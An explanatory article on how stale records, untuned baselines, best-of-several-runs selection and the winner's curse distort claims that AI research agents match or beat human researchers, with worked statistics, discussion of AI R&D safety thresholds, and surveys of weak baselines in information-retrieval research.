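# Unreliable baselines as a threat to measuring how far AI can automate research

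## Baselines, the state of the art and the claim that agents match human research

In machine learning, a *baseline* is an existing or simple method that researchers run next to a new one to show what the new one adds. The *state of the art* (SOTA) is the best known result on a given task, dataset and metric. Researchers need both because most scores mean little alone. For example, a program that sorts 87% of emails correctly could be good or bad, depending on how other programs do on the same emails.

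Over the past few years, companies and universities have used baselines and state-of-the-art results to test whether AI systems can do research themselves. Almost every report that an AI agent has matched or beaten human researchers compares the agent's result with a score from a published paper, a baseline that the evaluators ran, or the result of a human team. If that comparison score is wrong, the claim is wrong by the same amount, either in the agent's favour or against it.

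### The terms in one example

Suppose some researchers want a program that sorts a company's incoming emails into twenty topics. They have 50,000 emails that people have already labelled, and they set aside 5,000 as the *test set*, which they will use to measure the finished program and which it must not learn from. Their baseline, a decades-old statistical method that counts words, gets 80.0% of the test emails right. Their neural network gets 86.0%, higher than any earlier paper, so a public leaderboard records 86.0% as the state of the art.

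Before training the network, the researchers had to choose its *hyperparameters*, the settings it does not learn from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the network's internal weights move at each correction. *Tuning* means trying many settings and keeping the best, for instance by training the network at forty learning rates and comparing the results on another set of emails, separate from the test set. The tuning budget is the number of trials or the computing time they take.

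Scores also depend partly on chance. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order in which the network sees the emails. Two runs that differ only in their seed might score 85.6% and 86.2%, and that spread is the noise in the measurement. In a *reproduction*, someone else gets the reported result again, using the authors' code or following their description. For example, a student downloads the code, trains the network and gets 85.9%.

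A *research agent* is a language model with tools and a control program (its scaffold) that plans, runs and reports experiments. Given the emails and a day on one graphics processor, it might write the training code, try a dozen designs and submit the best. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term slightly more broadly, as any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research, provided that the system, not a person, chooses the next action within that stage.

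### How the claim comes about

With these pieces in place, it takes four steps to arrive at the statement that an agent exceeds the human state of the art.

1. An evaluator takes a task from a published paper: sort these emails, and measure accuracy on this test set.
2. The evaluator copies the paper's best number, 86.0%, as the *reference score*. Copying is free, whereas rerunning the method takes working code and computing time, so there is a standing temptation to skip the rerun.
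3. The agent gets the data, some hardware and a time limit, works alone, and hands in a program that scores 87.0%.
4. The evaluator subtracts. The *measured gap* is 87.0 − 86.0 = +1.0 percentage points, and because it is positive, the agent has "beaten" the human record.

Benchmarks such as AIRS-Bench repeat this over a set of tasks and average the results. Other evaluations compare the agent with a team of human experts given the same time limit, or with the ranking of human entrants in a public competition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the best-known of these evaluations and observe that most recent work gives the agent a fixed, narrow metric to improve. In several of the experiments they cite, agents reportedly outperformed human experts. One of these experiments was on speeding up the training of a small language model,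 and another was on using weaker models to train stronger ones.

Such a report compares the score from one agent run with one previously reported score. Readers take it to mean that agents can now find better methods than people have found, but the comparison supports that conclusion only if both scores come from the same test set, with comparable tuning and enough seeds to average out the noise.

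### Three faults in the reference score

The simplest fault is an error in the recorded state of the art. Someone may have mistyped the number or measured it on a different version of the test set, or a later paper may have beaten it without anyone updating the leaderboard. Suppose another group reached 89.0% eight months after the email paper, but the leaderboard still shows 86.0%. The agent's 87.0% then looks like a new record by one point when it is two points below the real one. An out-of-date record always favours the agent, because the true best result can only have risen. A typing error can help or hurt the agent. If someone enters 96.0% instead of 86.0%, an agent that is one point ahead appears nine points behind.

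A *tuned-baseline gap* is the amount by which an older method improves once it gets the same tuning budget as the method it is compared with. Suppose the email researchers had trained their network once, with settings left over from an earlier project, while the agent tried 200 combinations of settings. With 200 trials of its own, the old network reaches 87.4%. The tuned-baseline gap is 1.4 points, and the agent is 0.4 points behind instead of one point ahead. Unequal tuning usually makes the agent look better than it is. It also gives a wrong picture of what the agent did, because an inexpensive program for automated hyperparameter search, with no new idea, would have done as well or better. The bias runs the other way if the original researchers tuned their method for months and the agent had an afternoon.

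The remaining fault is an irreproducible result. Suppose the email researchers trained their network with ten different seeds and reported the best score, 86.0%. The ten runs average 84.5%, and nobody who reruns the code gets much more than that. An agent then designs a network that averages 85.3% over ten seeds, and reports that average. Its result is recorded as 0.7 points worse than the human state of the art, although its method is 0.8 points better on average. An agent that reproduced the published network perfectly and reported its average would be recorded as 1.5 points worse.

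Unreliable baselines can also understate what agents have achieved, although correcting stale records and untuned baselines mostly makes agents look worse. Authors report their best run, reviewers prefer papers that win, and leaderboards keep only the top entry. This selection favors luck as well as merit, so a published record tends to be better than what its method would achieve on a second try. Agents scored against such an inflated record look worse than they are. Finding that half the records in a benchmark cannot be reproduced is therefore a reason to think better of the agents that fell short of them.

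The same filters can inflate the agent's score, for example when a developer runs an agent twenty times and publishes the best attempt. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent's claim may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, or a result selected afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 working systems in their sample, 83% came with public code but only 38% came with the seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run, which is a large gap even though the sample is small. If luck has inflated both the agent's score and the baseline, the errors may cancel, but the difference between the two scores can't show whether they do.

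### Results that need no baseline

Some results can be judged without a baseline, so it doesn't matter how well competing methods were tuned. A proof is right or wrong regardless of what anyone else has proved, and a proof assistant (a program such as Lean that checks every step) can determine which. Ding and colleagues treat this as the purest case of verifiable work by agents, because acceptance depends on the checker rather than on a model's opinion.

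Even here, measuring the size of an advance requires a comparison. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts a result of August 2026 on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros bear on how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie on a particular line, where the best earlier bound was about 42%. The full Riemann hypothesis, which puts all of these zeros on the line, stayed open until November, when a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Lean can certify the 66% in the August result, but the 42% comes from a search of the literature and could be out of date. If an overlooked paper had already reached 70%, the proof would still be valid but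 the claim of a record would be false. People also still have to confirm that the formal statement the computer checked is the one that mathematicians care about.

Most research on AI itself has no such checker. A new training method, network design or prompt can only be judged better or worse than something else, by some amount, on some data. So although the agents' successes in mathematics are secure, they do not show that agents can do AI research.

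Using judges avoids the need for a copied reference score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and had the papers' authors grade the output as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the judges rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. A weakness of this method is that the judges knew a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The main agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, and as Gusev and Bernal Neira put it, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

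### What depends on the comparison

Safety policies give these measurements practical weight. Large AI developers have named levels of capability at which they plan stronger precautions, and automated AI research is among them. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a tracked category with its own evaluations for a "High" level, as the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show. Anthropic's definition is more explicit. It appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

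- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Both tests are comparisons, one with human staff and one with a past rate of progress. Agent benchmarks are relevant to the first, though Anthropic does not fix in advance which evaluations it will use to decide. For the second, the company has to double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

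A past rate of progress, though not strictly a baseline, serves as a reference score and can be wrong in the same ways. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had access to the private version of the report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With a figure that close to 2, a reference rate that is 1.5% too high is enough to hide a doubling.

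METR's own estimate, published in November, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and the reference period as March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the comparison is with the previous twelve months. The ratio is too low if AI tools were already speeding up the work in 2025, because the reference rate then includes some of the effect it should exclude, and too high if those months were unusually slow for some other reason. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

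The dispute over the threshold arose from such margins. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

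Forecasts rely on the same ratio. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and dates for advanced AI, had first based its forecast on the length of coding tasks that models can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what length would correspond to a fully automated programmer, and they came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's later report to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, a value that had less than a 4% chance for November under even their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best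 human team without AI. They name METR's report as the largest single reason for the change in their forecast.

How far the forecast date moves depends on which measurement is used. When Lifland and colleagues condition their main model on the 1.7-fold figure, the median date is February 2027; when they extrapolate from staff's self-reported speed-up, it is the middle of 2028. A forecast can also amplify errors in its inputs. Cotra reasons that if capabilities advance twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, and that in a simple economic model researchers' labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Replacing Cotra's 3 with 1.5 would reduce the labour speed-up from nine times to 2.25 times.

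## How a wrong reference score changes the measured gap

A stale record, an untuned baseline and a lucky run can all occur in the same comparison, and some of these errors cancel. It helps to write out what each of the two scores contains. The agent's reported score is the average its method would reach over many fresh runs, plus whatever the agent gained by reporting its best run, plus noise. The reference score is the average the baseline would reach with proper tuning, minus the tuned-baseline gap, plus any error in the recorded number, plus noise of its own. Subtracting one from the other gives:

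measured gap = true gap + tuned-baseline gap − recording error + selection gain + noise

The recording error is positive when the recorded number is too high, which makes the agent look worse.

Suppose a paper reports a score of 81 for a baseline that reaches 84 with proper tuning, and an agent scores 83. The measured gap is 83 − 81 = +2, but the true gap is 83 − 84 = −1, so the agent appears to lead but actually trails. The 3-point error is the amount by which the paper underreported the baseline.

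Recording errors can be much larger than this. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) examined the published scores of programs that learn to play Atari video games. The best score for Atlantis was 2,311,815, which they judged almost certainly wrong because no program could reach it in the 30 minutes of play that most papers allowed. Some papers allowed only five minutes, and in games where a good program never dies, that difference alone makes one paper's score six times another's.

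### The best of several runs

The selection gain follows from elementary probability. A single roll of a die averages 3.5, but reporting the higher of two rolls raises the average by almost a full point, to 4.47, even though the die is the same. The second average comes from the probability that the higher roll is at most each face value. For example, it is at most 4 only if both rolls are, which has probability (4/6)².

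For k runs of a program, the chance that the best score is at most x is the chance for one run, multiplied by itself k times: F(x)^k. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, the best of k runs exceeds the mean on average by s times

k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. Statisticians have tabulated this integral. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten. For 100 runs, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average distance between the lowest and highest draws at 5.015 standard deviations, and by symmetry the highest lies half of that above the mean.

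| Runs (k) | Expected lead of the best run over the mean | Chance that it beats one run of the same program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87s | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51s | 99% |

The last column does not assume a normal distribution. If an agent runs a program ten times and the baseline comes from a single run of the same program, the eleven runs are interchangeable, so the agent has the best one with probability 10/11. An agent that only renames a variable and reports its best run will therefore beat the baseline about nine times out of ten. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, that best run will on average score 0.9 points above the baseline's mean, which is a large enough gain for a paper in many fields.

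A test of statistical significance does not catch this. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same neural network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in a text. They randomly split the runs into two halves and treated the halves as competing methods. At the usual threshold, a sound procedure should find a significant difference between them at most 5% of the time. When they compared single runs, the test found one in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task. When they instead compared the best of 50 networks from each half, chosen by performance on separate development data, the figure was still 9% to 29%. The test correctly detected that one trained network was better than the other at labelling text, but this doesn't show which method would produce the better network with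 the next seed.

Choosing on separate data shrinks the selection gain. In the same experiment, a network's rank on the development data correlated only weakly with its rank on the test data (between about 0 and 0.42). At a correlation of 0.23, the best of 50 networks on the development data should score about half a standard deviation above average on the test data, compared with 2.25 standard deviations if it were chosen directly on the test data.

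Benchmarks for research agents have used both rules. *FML-bench* (2025) asked agents to improve baselines in existing machine-learning code. It compared a single baseline score with each agent's best test result from three rounds of up to 100 steps each. If all 300 steps had been reruns of the unchanged baseline with new seeds, the reported result would have been about 2.9 standard deviations above the baseline's mean. Such luck could easily explain one agent's rise from 65.5% to 65.7% on learning from few examples, but it can hardly explain the largest improvement on the generalisation task, from 22.5% to 50.4% accuracy. The revised version, *FML-bench* (2026), picks the agent's best program on validation data, tests it once on data the agent never saw, and averages the results of the three rounds.

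An agent's attempts usually differ in quality as well as luck, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. If the attempts' true quality has variance s² and measurement noise adds variance e², then on average s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the other attempts is real. For example, if true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of four attempts is expected to score about 2.3 points above average, of which about 0.5 is real and 1.8 is luck.

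Hu and Tang tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were improvements. When the models used the same 16 test questions in every round to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

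Noisy selection can also make the agent's actual result worse, because the agent builds on lucky attempts and discards good ones. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's research agent on 30 past machine-learning competitions. When the agent graded its own attempts on data splits that changed between attempts, it placed on average at the 57th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours and at the 56th after 72 hours. With fixed splits and hidden answers, it placed at the 72nd and then the 76th. Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting, in which the agent adapts too closely to its data, but here the agent kept improving while it searched against the same fixed data. The new procedure also removed bugs in the agent's own grading code, so noise may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a benchmark that gives agents noisy feedback understates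 what they could do with better feedback.

### How the winner depends on the tuning budget

Tuning also means keeping the best of many attempts, but the differences between settings are mostly real rather than random. A tuned score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many trials were run. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes publishing a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows the best validation score a researcher should expect for each tuning budget. It can be drawn from the trials of one random search, so it requires no extra training.

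Suppose four random settings of method A score 70, 76, 80 and 82. With a budget of one trial, the expected score is their mean, 77. With a budget of two, we draw twice from the four scores, with repeats allowed, and keep the better draw. The probability that this draw is at most 70 is (1/4)². For 76, 80 and 82, the corresponding probabilities are (2/4)², (3/4)² and 1. The probabilities that it is exactly 70, 76, 80 or 82 are therefore 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 79.5.

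Method B is less sensitive to its settings and scores 77, 78, 78 and 79. Its expected best score is 78 with one trial and 78.4 with two. So B leads by a point when each method gets one trial, and A leads by about a point when each gets two. Two research teams could each give both methods the same number of trials and still publish opposite conclusions.

Dodge and colleagues found such crossings in practice. In grading the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) had higher expected accuracy than a neural network up to about ten trials, after which the network overtook it. After 50 trials each, the best scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or in time. One trial took 39 seconds for the network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, so logistic regression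 can run 25 trials in the time the network takes to run one.

Dodge and colleagues also read the curves backwards to estimate how much tuning had produced published scores. One paper had compared its new model with three others on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. To match the published scores, they needed about two random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model. A larger budget raised every model substantially above its published score. These estimates are rough because they depend on the range of settings searched. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

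When an agent beats a baseline that had a larger budget, the difference in budget can't explain the agent's lead. If the agent ran 20 trials and the baseline had 1,500, more trials for the agent could only widen the lead. If the agent had 1,500 trials and the baseline had 20, the lead could come from the method, the budget or both.

The curves themselves contain errors. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate by Dodge and colleagues is too low on average, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over all six distinct pairs of method A's trials gives 80.3 instead of 79.5. In one simulation with 25 trials per method, this bias made the wrong method look better at budgets of 20 to 25. Chance variation remains even after the bias is removed. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*,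 drew two different samples of 25 trials from the same data and found that the curves crossed in one sample but not in the other. They replaced each line with a band that contains the true curve with a stated probability. With 48 trials each, they could establish that the language model DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor at every budget. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extrapolates the curve beyond the trials that have been run, by assuming a particular shape for the scores near the best settings. A few dozen trials can thus reveal a large tuned-baseline gap, but a gap of a few tenths of a point may need many more.

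### The winner's curse in published records

So far luck has raised the agent's score, but it also raises published records, as when the email researchers reported the best of their ten seeds. This can happen even if no author picks a best run. Suppose 20 laboratories each publish one run on a task, using equally good methods that average 84 with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs. The highest of the 20 will be about 84 + 1.87 × 0.6 = 85.1, and that becomes the state of the art. Anyone who reruns the winning method once should expect 84, and will score below the record 20 times out of 21.

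A result that attracts notice because it is large is, on average, an overestimate, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. A stricter filter makes the overestimate worse. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* illustrates this with brain-imaging data, where a stricter significance threshold lets through fewer false findings but exaggerates the size of those that pass. A leaderboard that keeps only the top entry applies about the strictest filter possible.

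BERT, a language model that broke records in 2018 on a widely used set of language tests, may be an example. Dodge and colleagues note that another team extending the model matched BERT's published test results by reporting the best of 20 or 100 random initialisations. A student who reran the same code once would probably have scored lower and might have suspected a bug.

The winner's curse is larger when the competitors are closer in quality. If the true quality of the 20 laboratories' methods varied with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of being equal, more than 90% of the winner's lead would be due to merit under Hu and Tang's formula, and the record would be only about 0.3 points too high. The curse is strongest on mature benchmarks, where the top entries differ by less than the noise between seeds. An agent is also likely to find only small improvements on these benchmarks.

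In the earlier example, suppose that the published 81 was the best of ten runs and the agent's 83 the best of five, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. The baseline as published then averages 80.2, so the recording error is +0.8 and the tuned-baseline gap is 84 − 80.2 = 3.8. The agent's selection gain is 0.6, so its method averages 82.4. The true gap is 82.4 − 84 = −1.6, and the measured gap is −1.6 + 3.8 − 0.8 + 0.6 = +2. If an evaluator corrected only the inflated published score, the agent's measured lead would grow from 2 points to 2.8, further from the true gap.

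### Normalised scores

To average over tasks with different units, evaluators usually convert each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − floor) / (reference score − floor)

The floor is typically what random guessing achieves, and a value of 1 means that the agent has matched the reference. Because the reference is now in the denominator, an error in it multiplies the result instead of shifting it. With a floor of 50, the agent at 83 gets 33/31 = 1.06 against the published baseline of 81, and 33/34 = 0.97 against the tuned baseline of 84. If the floor is 78, perhaps because a trivial method does that well, the same three-point error lowers the agent's result from 5/3 = 1.67 to 5/6 = 0.83. An error in the reference changes the result most on tasks where the reference is only slightly better than the floor.

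The choice of human reference score can greatly change a program's reported performance on Atari games. Researchers conventionally set 0% at a random player's score and 100% at the score of a human tester from an early paper. By that measure, a 2017 program called Rainbow had a median of about 200% across the games. When Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's scores with human world records, the same program's median fell to 4.2%. On the original scale, the world records had a median of 4,400%. Both references are legitimate, but only the world records could support the claim that a program is "superhuman". *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises by the tester's scores and describes the tester as a professional, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues call the same scores a beginner's.

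A wrong baseline has a different effect on other scales. The revised FML-bench divides the agent's improvement by the difference between the best and worst possible scores, so a three-point error in a baseline's accuracy shifts the result by 0.03 on every task. AIRS-Bench uses a logarithmic scale.

### Levels and trends

Evaluators who know their reference is imperfect sometimes reply that they care more about progress over time than about any one level. They are partly right, because a fixed wrong reference on a single task shifts or stretches every agent's result in the same way. The agents keep their order, and an agent that gained four points in a year still gained four points.

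An error in the reference score shifts the date at which agents pass it by the size of the error divided by the yearly rate of improvement. If scores rise 4 points a year, a baseline that is 3 points too low moves the date nine months earlier. At 1 point a year the same error moves it by three years, and at 12 points a year by three months. Crossing dates are therefore less sensitive to bad baselines when progress is fast, provided that it stays fast until agents reach the reference. Scores often flatten near the top of a scale, where a small error can again shift the date by years.

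A wrong reference score can change the order of agents when their scores are averaged across tasks, though not within a single task. Suppose two tasks both have a floor of 50 and a recorded reference of 80. Agent X scores 80 and 65 on them, and agent Y scores 70 and 74. X's normalised average is 0.75 and Y's is 0.73. If the true reference on the first task is 90, the averages become 0.63 and 0.65, and Y is ahead. X had led only because the low reference gave the first task too much weight.

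A trend is also misleading if the error changes over time. Suppose agents are 6 points below a recorded state of the art and gain 4 points a year. They appear to pass it after 18 months. If people are meanwhile improving the true record by 1 point a year and nobody updates the leaderboard, agents actually pass the true record after two years. The selection gain can also change. As running agents gets cheaper, a developer who used to report the best of five runs may report the best of 100, which adds 1.35 standard deviations to the score even if the agent hasn't improved.

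### Averaging over many tasks

Errors in reference scores should largely cancel out across a benchmark of 20 or 50 tasks if they are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If each reference is off by about 3 points in a random direction, the average over 20 tasks is off by about 3/√20, or 0.7 points, and more tasks reduce the error further.

Adding more tasks doesn't shrink errors that all go in the same direction. If every baseline is between 0 and 6 points short of its tuned score, and 3 points short on average, the average measured gap is about 3 points too high whether the benchmark has 20 tasks or 2,000. The larger benchmark also has narrower error bars, so the inflated gap looks more certain.

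Several of the errors tend to shift the measured gap in the same direction. A stale record is always too low. More tuning, done properly, rarely makes a baseline worse, so an under-tuned baseline is rarely too high. Reporting the best run always raises the agent's score, and the developer usually does this on every task. The winner's curse has the opposite effect on every task, so it can offset these errors, but not necessarily by the same amount. Tasks from the same paper or code library are also likely to share mistakes, and if 20 tasks have only five independent sources of error, their errors average out no better than those of five independent tasks.

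The scoring rule alone can push errors on different tasks in the same direction. The revised FML-bench scores any result below the baseline as zero. An agent with no effect would still beat the baseline by luck about half the time, and only those results would count. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the agent would average +0.4 points, however many tasks there are. This probably matters little for the benchmark's overall ranking, because three tasks with very large gains supply about half of the leading agent's average. It could matter a good deal on a task where all six agents gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

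Hu and Tang's experiments separate the two kinds of error. When they scored the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, the average overstatement of the gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Averaging over many runs would reduce that scatter but would not have removed the overstatement, which came from choosing and scoring instructions on the same questions.

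Rerunning the baselines is the equivalent, for reference scores, of using fresh questions. An evaluator can estimate the shared error by rerunning a random sample of them. If ten baselines drawn at random from a large benchmark improve by an average of 3 points when properly tuned, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average shortfall for the whole benchmark is about 3 points, with a standard error of 0.6.

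## Surveys of published scores in information retrieval

Since 2009, researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have been checking how far published baselines fall short. More than a hundred papers in the field report scores on the same few public test sets, so researchers can compare results from different years without rerunning any of them.

### How a search engine gets its score

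Most of these papers study *ad hoc retrieval*, the task of ranking a fixed set of documents for a new query so that the relevant ones come first. The test sets come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which a US government standards agency has run since 1992. The organisers hand out documents and search topics, research teams send back ranked lists called *runs*, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Afterwards anyone can use the documents, topics and judgments to score a new method.

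The usual score is *average precision*. Each relevant document gets a value equal to the share of relevant documents among everything ranked at or above it, or zero if the engine missed it. Average precision is the mean of these values. For example, if four documents are relevant to a query, and an engine puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so the average precision is 0.54. Researchers then average this score over all the topics in the collection.

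### A decade of improvements without a trend

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, asked whether ten years of reported improvements had produced better search engines. They collected the scores on TREC collections from papers at SIGIR, the field's main conference, from 1998 to 2008, and at a second conference, CIKM, from 2004 to 2008. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper on the same survey by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counted 108 papers, 90 of them about improving ranking.

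The survey plotted each experiment at its year of publication, as a line from the baseline's score to the score with the new technique. Horizontal lines marked the best, upper-quartile and median runs from the original TREC event. If researchers had been building on each other's results, the plotted scores would have risen over time. On the collection from the seventh TREC, they fluctuated within the upper half of the original runs for ten years. A paper's final score depended more on how good its baseline was than on when it appeared.

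Across the collections, baselines often scored below the median original run, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic one. The best run is a demanding comparison because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, the top entry in a large pool is partly lucky. They were still surprised that later authors, who had hindsight, so rarely beat it. Luck in the top run also doesn't explain why baselines were often below the median.

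The same kind of chart showed that published scores kept rising on a 2003 task in which search engines looked for the key web pages on a broad topic. The flat lines elsewhere are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

Nobody had noticed the stagnation, probably because few papers were comparable with each other. The survey covered 11 base collections, but authors had created 83 test sets by taking subsets and combining them. Few papers used a standard search engine as the baseline either. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the seventh TREC collection, better than all but four of the results published since then.

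In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) ran five public search engines, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. They compared each year's original entries with these fixed systems and found that the entries had not improved overall.

The survey's own comparison was partly unfair, however. A TREC topic has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, pointed out that the best original runs typically used all three, while many later papers used only the title, which is closer to what people type into a search box. When they compared title-only results with the best original title-only run, they found that published systems had beaten that run more than once on every collection they replotted, and that most published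 systems had beaten it on two collections. Weak baselines were still common, but the claim that search had not improved at all was too strong.

A flat trend in published scores can have causes other than weak baselines. Scores may have reached a ceiling, since no engine can get a perfect score if human assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. Kharazmi and colleagues mention one small study that found some support for this explanation. They also mention another that found ideal queries which nearly doubled the baseline's score, so there was probably still room to improve.

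### Whether gains add up

A weak baseline would do little harm if a technique that improved it by 3 points also improved the best available system by 3 points. Retrieval researchers call this property *additivity*. It fails when two techniques use the same information. Suppose one technique adds "automobile" to a query about cars because the word appears in the top results, and another adds it from a dictionary of synonyms. Each improves a plain keyword search, but a search engine that already uses one gains little from the other.

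Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the gains from common techniques are additive by switching the techniques on and off in a single search engine. The gains were additive on average but not in every case, because each technique's benefit depended on which others were on.

Kharazmi and colleagues ran a harder test on newer techniques. They took 71 runs that teams had submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2011 and applied nine methods of *diversification*, which reorders results to cover several meanings of a query (for "jaguar", both the animal and the car). They grouped the runs by original score into 19 weak, 42 medium and 10 strong. One method, xQuAD, significantly improved 95% of the weak runs, 60% of the medium runs and 10% of the strong runs. Five of the nine methods made between 20% and 80% of the strong runs significantly worse. The strong runs could still have been improved, since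 an ideal reordering of the same documents scored on average 24% higher than the diversified runs. In a second dataset of 30 runs, a technique for searching short social-media posts improved most of the weaker runs and none of the strongest.

Testing on many weak baselines did not solve the problem. Methods that improved more of the weak baselines tended to harm fewer of the strong ones, but did not reliably improve the strong ones.

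*On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research* (Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues, 2017) found that Kharazmi and colleagues had under-tuned the new methods in this experiment. They had used the same value, 0.9, in every run for the xQuAD setting that balances relevance against variety. With that value, Akcay and colleagues got significant improvements on 3 of the 10 strong runs. When they tuned the setting separately for each run, on other queries, the number rose to 7. They did not retest the methods that had harmed results the most, so those findings stand.

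Both experiments are relevant to research agents, which often start from the code a benchmark supplies. If that code is weak, an agent's 3-point gain is poor evidence of how much its idea would improve the best system. Adding the idea to the best system with its old settings can be just as misleading, because the idea may need new settings there.

### Neural networks against a tuned baseline

According to Lin (2018), Armstrong and colleagues also built an online database where researchers could compare their scores with everyone else's, but it was never widely used. Lin's opinion piece, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, argues that little had changed in ten years. By then many researchers were using neural networks to rank documents. Lin compared the scores in two recent papers, left unnamed, with those of much older methods on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles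 with 249 usable topics.

The older methods were BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words and a correction for document length. RM3 is a form of query expansion that searches once, adds characteristic words from the top results to the query, and searches again. Lin tuned both by trying every point on a grid. The ranges listed imply 760 settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. Lin chose the settings on some of the queries and scored them on the others, so the large number of trials should not have inflated the result.

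In the first paper, the best neural network scored 0.2971, which was 0.011 above the paper's query-expansion baseline of 0.2865. Lin's tuned version of query expansion scored 0.2973, also 0.011 above that baseline, so none of the reported gain remained. Part of the difference between the two baselines came from Lin's use of BM25 instead of another word-matching formula, and the paper's authors could have used BM25 too.

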